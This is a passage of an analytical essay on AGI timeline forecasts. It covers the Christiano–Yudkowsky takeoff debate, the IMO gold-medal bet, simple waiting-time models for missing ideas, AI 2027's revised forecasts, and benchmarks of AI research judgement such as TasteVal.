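Christiano mainly accuses Yudkowsky of overconfidence. Yudkowsky's argument depends on AI changing so much that a system must leap from low intelligence to high. Christiano sees no need for such a leap with foreseeable methods, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. He thinks Yudkowsky's certainty about sharp gains comes from arguments that don't make sense and a poor use of the comparison with apes. He also says Yudkowsky would have done badly on many predictions over the previous ten years if he had made them. This claim is hard to assess because Yudkowsky didn't make those predictions.

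A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that believers in a simple core have a cognitive bias. The commenter thinks the methods behind LLMs are very simple, but don't feel simple to people who can list all the parts: attention, layers of artificial neurons, a rule for adjusting them, and a large amount of text. Nobody can list the parts of whatever the cortex does, so on this account, Byrnes mistakes everyone's ignorance of the details, including his own, for simplicity in the brain itself.

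This explanation is clever, and it would account for why the missing idea always seems simpler than the ones already found. But it doesn't address Byrnes's arguments from the size of the genome and the short time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, which don't depend on how it feels to think about the brain. People who study the brain also disagree with each other. The commenter defers to Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist who thinks machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex", while Byrnes, who also studies the brain, thinks the most important secret still hasn't been found.

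Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that predictions of AI doom can't be falsified. They write that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to, only a central figure, Yudkowsky. They have a stake in this, since their essay opens by saying that critics accuse their own work of leading to the destruction of the world. Still, the charge has some force against the sudden view, because a theory in which nothing much happens until the end is compatible with almost anything we might observe before then.

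In the 2021 debate, each side made the same accusation against the other. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he pointed to a possible test, Christiano said the present world was too unlike the conditions his theory was about. Christiano had already said that a big commercial application of AI would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever insight in a field where few people were working. He now offered to bet on any event Yudkowsky named. Yudkowsky admitted that he also found it hard to name such an event, because he thinks the future is mostly unpredictable.

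Byrnes has made a riskier prediction, that no LLM will ever build a billion-dollar business by itself. He expects to find out "quite soon" whether he is right about the limits of LLMs. But his forecast of a sudden jump has no such deadline, and LLMs could fail as he predicts without anyone ever finding the simple core.

Another participant in the same comment thread accused people of holding a "cached belief", an old conclusion that they keep after the reasons for it have gone. The participant argued that the success of LLMs had led people to expect AGI within about ten years, and that many seemed to keep expecting it even when they assumed LLMs would stall. Greenblatt defended putting some weight on a new method, partly because computing power had become cheap. After he gave his estimate of about 20% over the next decade if progress stalled, the other participant was no longer sure that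 they disagreed. Some of the disagreement about what drives people's beliefs may come from guessing at beliefs that nobody has stated.

People's beliefs also tend to match their work. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* divides the field into "Prosers", who expect advanced AI to resemble existing methods, and "Poets". It places Christiano and most safety researchers in industry among the Prosers, and Yudkowsky's institute among the Poets, though Yudkowsky himself fits only partly. Working with LLMs every day may make other paradigms easy to forget. But people who already expect LLMs to become AGI also have a reason to join the companies that build them, so the link does not show whether the belief or the job came first. The same is true of Byrnes, whose research on brain-like AI matters most if such AI is coming.

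### People who changed their minds

Abram Demski, who wrote the debate on timelines with Benson-Tilsen, says that over several years his estimates depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. He thought superintelligence was probably decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years away after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau.

Demski also changed his mind in response to evidence. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, he concluded that the leading companies could change their methods when the old ones stopped producing gains. The report *AI 2027* then persuaded him that LLMs need not improve at everything, so long as they keep improving at the skills that speed up AI research. Benson-Tilsen eventually told him to "argue or update", and Demski took up the debate partly to test his latest view.

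Demski noted that OpenAI's models wrote like a schoolchild in 2018 and like an undergraduate by 2023, and said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from text that humans wrote. Demski agreed that this defeated his argument as stated. He kept his conclusion, but defended it by pointing to newer training methods, which reward a model for correct answers and so are not necessarily limited to what people have written. The transcript alone doesn't show whether this was a sensible response to a good objection or a sign that his first argument had never been his real reason.

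Yudkowsky similarly said in November 2021 that spending so much time arguing with Hanson had made him "much too conservative" about when AI would arrive and how soon it would show general ability. The arguments affected his judgement for years, even though few people would call him deferential.

Yudkowsky had also changed his view of how likely a small group was to overtake large laboratories. In a follow-up discussion, Holden Karnofsky asked whether he still expected a few people with $1–10 million a year to overtake laboratories with more than $1 billion. Yudkowsky replied that it was certainly possible but, with some hesitation, said he no longer thought it the most likely outcome. He explained that many of the most interesting recent results had come from people who spent huge amounts on computing, which had been much less true in 2008.

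The cost of recent results changed his mind about the size of the team but barely affected his belief in a sudden breakthrough. He still thought the trouble would probably begin when some innovation made it possible, with a lot of computing power, to take a necessary step that had been impossible. The best-known advocate of the small team had thus largely separated the two questions seven months before Christiano criticised him for his old view.

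### The olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky did give probabilities for one event, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six very hard problems for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that this would happen at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said his probability was at least 16%.

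Christiano proposed a rule for how much the result should count. Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16%, and Christiano had put it at 8%. If an AI won, an observer who had trusted them equally should therefore trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won, the observer should trust Christiano only 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, because they had given that outcome 92% and 84% respectively. Christiano soon moved the rule to a footnote, because neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

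OpenAI announced the result on 19 July 2025. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes the company as saying that an experimental reasoning LLM had reached gold-medal level under the rules for human contestants. The model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, also quotes the company as saying it had not used a narrow method built for the task. A public prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

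Christiano had explained in advance why the result would be weak evidence about his and Yudkowsky's theories. AI theorem-proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in it, and it mattered little to the economy, so his claims about crowded and valuable fields did not apply. He and Yudkowsky also favoured similar methods for the problem. He called the forecast mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

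Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for a better bet. Yudkowsky listed events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, or the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano did not expect the first to happen in time either. He was happy to bet on the second, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was about to end, when he would have little time to collect.

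The olympiad result was early but not very sudden, because AI had reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, a year before gold. Christiano had said beforehand that a silver or bronze would not surprise him or change his views. He had separately given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and that forecast held up, since OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems and missed the last one.

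A gold medal could also have meant less than it seemed to. A former jury member of a similar contest commented that special-purpose programs can solve many of the geometry problems mechanically. In a favourable year, he or she said, a machine might score 35 points out of 42 without anything like general ability. The system that succeeded was a general LLM, which is evidence against the view that LLMs would be stuck on problems of this kind. But it doesn't support the idea that a breakthrough would come from a small team or a new paradigm.

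Christiano had said that a gold medal for an AI would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, or somewhat less if the AI could not do the hardest problems. He thought a win would suggest that people's effort and engineering, rather than a slow, smooth increase in the size of models, limit AI. Bayes' rule requires a larger change after an unlikely result than after a likely one. If gold had an 8% chance and would have raised his estimate to 50%, then 4 of his original 30 percentage points lay in worlds where an AI won. Without a gold medal, his estimate should have fallen only to 26 ÷ 92, or about 28%.

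### What would test the diagnoses

Each explanation of why people believe what they do implies something about how they will react to news.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Sceptics defer to institutions | They change their minds when leading companies or respected researchers do |
| Sceptics think only of LLMs | A reminder that other methods exist changes their minds without any new facts |
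| Sceptics follow base rates | They adjust in both directions, and can say beforehand by how much |
| Believers mistake ignorance for simplicity | Learning how the brain works makes a simple core seem less likely to them |
| Believers' views fit any outcome | Hardly any result changes their minds |

The few recorded cases fit the third row best, at least for the two most prominent sceptics. Christiano announced his adjustments before the olympiad. He also believed that most people in deep learning would give a higher probability than Yudkowsky's 16%, so he was not deferring to the specialists, which made him uneasy. Greenblatt counts the enormous investment in AI as evidence that roughly halves the odds of the sudden view. That would lower someone's probability from 50% to 33%, but from 95% only to about 90%.

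The last row does not fit Yudkowsky very well. When EfficientZero appeared, he said that the result, if true, would flatly falsify Christiano's view of modern AI, because he thought the program learned ten to a hundred times faster than earlier ones. After others put the gain at about fourfold, he agreed that this was normal progress for two years of software development. He later told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", and partly blamed his mistake on his haste to share exciting news. He would not have needed to concede if his beliefs could fit any evidence. However, the concession concerned only one program, and his wider view did not change.

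The people in these cases argue about AI in public and are used to giving probabilities, so they may be the least likely to show the failings that critics describe. The reader who had forgotten about other kinds of AI may be more typical. To find out, researchers could ask several hundred people how likely a sudden jump is, after first asking a random half to spend ten minutes thinking about how AI might advance without LLMs. If Byrnes is right, the two groups should give clearly different answers. A second round after an important result could show whether people respond to the result itself or wait for the leading companies to react. Byrnes, Yudkowsky and their critics don't report having tried anything like this in these exchanges.

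## How each view changes a timeline

Two people can both expect AGI in 20 years, on average, and still disagree about whether it could come in the next five. They may differ only on the size question, with one thinking a single idea is missing and the other thinking ten are.

### Waiting for one idea or for ten

Suppose AGI needs k more ideas, and researchers find them one after another, at random moments, at an average rate of r a year. The average wait for the last idea is then k/r years. The chance that it arrives within t years is

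1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

The long product is the chance that fewer than k ideas have been found by then. Statisticians call this pattern of waiting times a gamma distribution.

If one idea is missing and researchers find ideas at a rate r of 0.05 a year, the average wait is 20 years. The average is the same if ten ideas are missing and researchers find them ten times as fast, at 0.5 a year, but the two cases differ greatly in other ways.

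| | One idea missing | Ten ideas missing |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 20 years | 20 years |
| Median wait | 14 years | 19 years |
| Chance within 5 years | 22% | 0.03% |
| Chance within 10 years | 39% | 3% |
| Chance within 40 years | 86% | 99.5% |
| Middle 80% of outcomes | 2 to 46 years | 12 to 28 years |

People who think advanced AI needs one more idea should accept that it could plausibly arrive within five years or take fifty, while people who think it needs ten more can nearly rule out both.

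The amount of warning differs too. With one idea missing, the chance of a discovery in the coming year is always about 5%. Even after ten years of failure, the average remaining wait would still be 20 years. With ten ideas missing, people can measure progress by counting discoveries. Each discovery makes the expected date two years earlier, and each year without one makes it a year later. Once researchers have nine of the ten, they have a 39% chance of finding the last one within a year.

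Only missing ideas count towards k, so the column for one idea applies to someone who thinks researchers already know 99 of the 100 parts of intelligence.

This simplified calculation assumes the same average time for both cases, which makes each of the ten ideas ten times easier to find than the single one. If each were as hard as the single one, and researchers had to find them in order, the ten would take an average of 200 years. If people could work on all ten at once, the average would fall to about 59 years, including about 20 years between finding the ninth and the tenth. During that wait, people would still not know when the tenth idea was coming, much as if only one had ever been missing.

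Because nobody knows r, a long period without a discovery is evidence that r is low. Suppose a forecaster thinks r is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.02. After ten years without a discovery, the chance that the faster rate is right drops from 50% to 14%. The calculation also assumes that AGI exists as soon as somebody has the last idea, whereas Greenblatt would expect a good deal of work after that. Its least realistic assumption is probably that r stays constant, because computing gets cheaper, researchers come and go, and AI has begun to do some of the research.

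### What the rate depends on

The small-group question affects a timeline by determining what r depends on. If anybody with ordinary equipment can find the missing idea, r is roughly the number of people looking multiplied by each person's chance of success per year. Two thousand researchers who each have a 1 in 40,000 chance per year give a rate of 0.05, or an average wait of 20 years. Doubling the number of researchers cuts the wait to 10 years, and it hardly matters what happens to the giant data centres. If finding the idea takes large experiments, r depends on budgets, so a collapse in AI investment or a treaty that limits computing could add many years to the wait.

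People who expect a large company to build advanced AI first can follow spending on chips, the size of training runs, and how much of the companies' research is done by AI. People who expect a small group to do it would learn more from obscure papers, especially any theory of the cortex that someone turns into a program that learns. Watching would help them less, though, because such a paper may go unnoticed until late.

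In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he would like AGI to come later, but he doubts that current efforts to delay it help much, because they focus on LLMs. He thinks researchers looking for a replacement for LLMs can tell campaigners that they dislike LLMs too, and he complains that nearly all of these researchers already describe their work in terms of safety.

### Dates from people who think something is missing

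Byrnes's forecast of "probably 5 to 25 years" dates from June 2025, so it covers roughly 2030 to 2050. He doubts that anyone will get there in under five years, judging by where researchers are now. But he doesn't rule out 2030, because the field went from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023 while also having to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts, and he expects the next paradigm to need neither. To people who think 25 years is far too long, he answers that clever people can work on a hard problem for decades without solving it.

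Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years doesn't fit a single missing idea very well. If only one random discovery were needed, the chance of it happening in that period would be at most a little over 50%, whatever the rate of discovery. If three were needed, and researchers made one every five years on average, the chance of the last one happening in that period would be 80%. Byrnes may therefore think several steps remain, even though he expects the finished method to look simple.

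In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) also expects current methods to fall short and thinks few insights remain to be found. Writing in March 2025, Ruthenis guessed 5 to 15 years, and thought the discovery could come from a major laboratory or a new start-up. Ruthenis added that the other predictions might no longer hold if AI "solved" mathematics, which Ruthenis did not expect. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 20 months later. It is only one theorem, but it comes close enough to meeting that condition that the old dates need to be reconsidered.

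Greenblatt's estimate for a world in which current progress stalls is lower. In June 2025 he gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving within a decade in that case. If a single idea is missing, that implies a rate of 0.022 a year and an average wait of 45 years. One of his reasons is that researchers can now cheaply do training runs that use about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. If AGI needs roughly that much, many more people will soon be able to try. A sceptic asked why a lifetime should be the right comparison, when evolution used vastly more computation to design the brain. Greenblatt gives some weight to both comparisons, but less to evolution because he considers it very wasteful.

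His overall forecast is much earlier. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and that his median for AI that beats everyone at any job is around 2033. If today's methods run out, he gives AGI only about a one in five chance by 2035, so his early forecast depends mostly on those methods continuing to work.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) comes closest to counting breakthroughs. It defines AGI as AI that could replace people, at a competitive cost, in more than 95% of economic activity. By its count, the roughly two years from GPT-4 to o3 brought one major breakthrough, training models to reason. It argues that AGI needs several more, probably including a way for AI to keep learning on the job and a way to use notes and other outside information. In its slow scenario, major breakthroughs come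 only once every few years, and by 2035 AI has disrupted some industries without changing how society as a whole works. In its fast scenario, they come at least once a year, but AGI is still hard to imagine before the end of 2028.

If four breakthroughs are missing, the average wait is four years at a rate of one a year and twelve years at a rate of one every three years. People who agree about what is missing can therefore still differ by eight years in their forecasts.

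Demski's count is similar, though he draws a bolder conclusion. In their July 2025 debate, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reports that Demski gives about a 50% chance that AI able to improve itself rapidly and without limit will exist by 2029. Demski describes two big changes in method in the previous four years, first training on people's ratings and then on problems with checkable answers. He says each raised the limit on what an LLM can learn.

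Two changes in four years is a rate of 0.5 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least two more within four years is 59%, of at least four more 14%, and of at least ten more about 1 in 20,000. Demski's 50% makes sense if about two more changes would be enough. Benson-Tilsen thinks "a bunch of algorithmic ideas" are missing, and argues that AGI is far from certain to arrive within ten years. Each view is reasonable given its assumption about how much is missing. But Demski also favors an early date because AI might find the remaining ideas itself.

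### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of that kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Scott Alexander, who worked on it, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that it showed something like an "80th percentile fast scenario", which was faster than the team's median but too likely to dismiss. Many people took the title as a prediction.

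The team now forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. When the team released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was late 2029. Some newspapers reported that he had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity, but AI Futures Project said in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) that their articles contained substantial errors. By April his median was earlier, at mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That summer, Rodriguez and Cox summarised an interview in which he put the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028.

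In its update of 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if events continued at 75% of that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. The team got some things wrong, including a Chinese government push to merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

The team's favourite method starts from "coding uplift", the number of times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the team tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes it grows exponentially:

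months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The data behind these estimates are poor. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the typical answer rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people who build AI may well exaggerate how much it helps them. METR measured only 1.04 to 1.2, and thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Even so, starting from 1.04 instead of 2 moves the date only to spring 2030, although it makes the present gain 25 times smaller. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect than it seems to, because it applies to every doubling.

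The team also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue and METR's measurements of task length. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The methods are less independent than they look, because the same few people chose the settings for all three and each extends a trend from the same few years. The team admits that it may have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed its views.

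More importantly for the size question, all three methods assume that no essential idea is missing. They estimate when present trends will reach a certain level, so someone who agreed with every number could still expect AGI much later if they thought an idea was missing. The forecasts also assume that governments and companies do nothing to slow AI down.

With Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Project's model has a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence. Byrnes and Ruthenis, who both think something is missing, give ranges that only begin at about that date. Byrnes's range runs to about 2050 and Ruthenis's to about 2040.

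Opinion in the field has also swung back and forth. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on such subjects, said in January 2026 that short timelines spread through the AI world after the first reasoning models, but that later in 2025 people pushed their forecasts back further than where they had been before those models existed. Under steady counting, if ten ideas were missing and researchers found one, the expected date should come forward by two years. For it to end up later than before, people must have decided that more ideas were missing than they had thought, or that discoveries come more slowly.

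### When AI speeds up the search

Suppose ten ideas are missing and researchers initially find them at a rate of 0.5 a year, but each discovery makes AI better at research and raises the rate by half. The average wait for all ten falls from 20 years, at a constant rate, to 5.9. The first five ideas take 5.2 of those years, and the last five take about eight months.

If a hundred ideas were missing, the average wait would be 6.0 years, only about five weeks longer. Someone could therefore agree with Hanson that intelligence has a great many parts and still expect AGI soon. This feedback-driven progress would look gradual for years, then speed up sharply near the end.

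If the speed-up has a limit, the number of missing ideas matters a great deal again. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, holds that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. *What Indicators Should We Watch* applies it to AI research. If AI can't speed up a quarter of the work, such as waiting for a training run to finish, research can never go more than four times as fast. With that limit, ten ideas take an average of 7.8 years and a hundred take about 53.

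In the essay's slow scenario, AI only doubles the speed of the people looking for breakthroughs. Kokotajlo's estimate of the speedup in coding alone had already reached a doubling by August 2026. But coding is only part of research, so the scenario could still turn out right.

For someone who thinks a single idea is missing, the timeline depends on whether AI helps to find that idea. If AI tripled the rate of discovery, the average wait would fall from 20 years to under seven, and the chance of a discovery within five years would rise from 22% to 53%. Byrnes expects LLMs to help only as search engines and programming tools do. He also isn't sure he would care if LLMs did find the new paradigm, because he is worried about what comes after it.

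### How good is AI at choosing experiments?

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how well AI does the parts of research that take judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one of them. The AI model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results. A second AI, the same one every time, writes the code and runs the experiments, so a model can't score well just by being good at programming. The test has eight tasks from AI research, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip.

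Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same AI assistant. The best human attempt at each task was the standard. If the best human reached some score after 20 hours of computing and a model reached it after 10, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. If a shortage of chips for experiments limits research, an AI that needs fewer experiments loosens that limit without any new chips.

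AI has become much quicker at reaching a good answer. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored speed and compared only the final scores, they found no acceleration. Those scores, relative to the experts', had doubled about every 15 months throughout.

The models also produced no new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most either followed a known recipe or combined known parts, a few changed one of the parts, and none contained a component new to the literature. A search through some 1,600 other experiments from the best runs also found none. The human experts had none either. About 92% of their submissions used or combined published methods, and the other 8% modified one. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so the result doesn't show that people are better at it than models.

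*TasteVal* affects the two kinds of timeline differently. If a long list of refinements remains, AI has become very good at that work, and the date should move closer. If progress depends on one idea that nobody has had, *TasteVal* is weak evidence about when somebody will have it, and the Riemann proof is better evidence.

The tasks were also tidier than real research because each came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the tasks, the models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Models also did too little to rule out luck. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much results varied between runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. On the other hand, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and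 an attempt by a human expert cost $9,123, so a company could afford about 30 AI attempts for the price of one human attempt.

*TasteVal* gives the models their problems, and choosing which problems are worth solving is an important part of research. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six leading models to propose and rank small experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing. Another AI then attempted all 415 experiments. AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The models' top-ranked experiments did better than randomly picked ones, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the ones the models had proposed first.

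Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found in *TASTE* that models were worse than human researchers at judging proposals for AI safety research. A reader objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss and revise their verdicts, and that before doing so they agreed with one another no better than chance. So it isn't clear how far behind the models are.

### From better research to an earlier date

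Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Better research judgement alone made progress go faster and faster in 88% of simulations, up from 51%.

They call this a naive extrapolation. It generously assumes that the trend on a single chip also holds for experiments on thousands of chips, and that the kinds of judgement they left out, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the kind they tested. Kanke's results give some reason to doubt the second assumption.

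The AI Futures Project had already added a source of delay to its own model. A better training method has no effect until somebody uses it to train a new AI, which takes time. The August model simulates those training runs, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, a member of the team, also suspects that real research has more steps that must happen in order than any simple model includes. In a quarter of his simulations, he therefore sets a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. He also shortens the longest takeoffs, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chipmaking.

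In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls the speed of this feedback one of the biggest unknowns in his forecast. He writes that some formula must determine how much progress AI talent and computing power produce, but nobody knows how it behaves.

*The economics of recursive self-improvement*, a 2026 paper by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, proposes such a formula. As Jaffe and Sherburn describe it, AI progress can sustain itself only if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index raises effective research effort by about 15%. Cunningham's team estimated an increase of only about 9%, but left out research judgement. With the *TasteVal* trend included, progress sustains itself across most of the range the team considers plausible, if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains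 itself only in the upper half of that range. If experiments also take more than about 30% of the budget, progress doesn't sustain itself at all.
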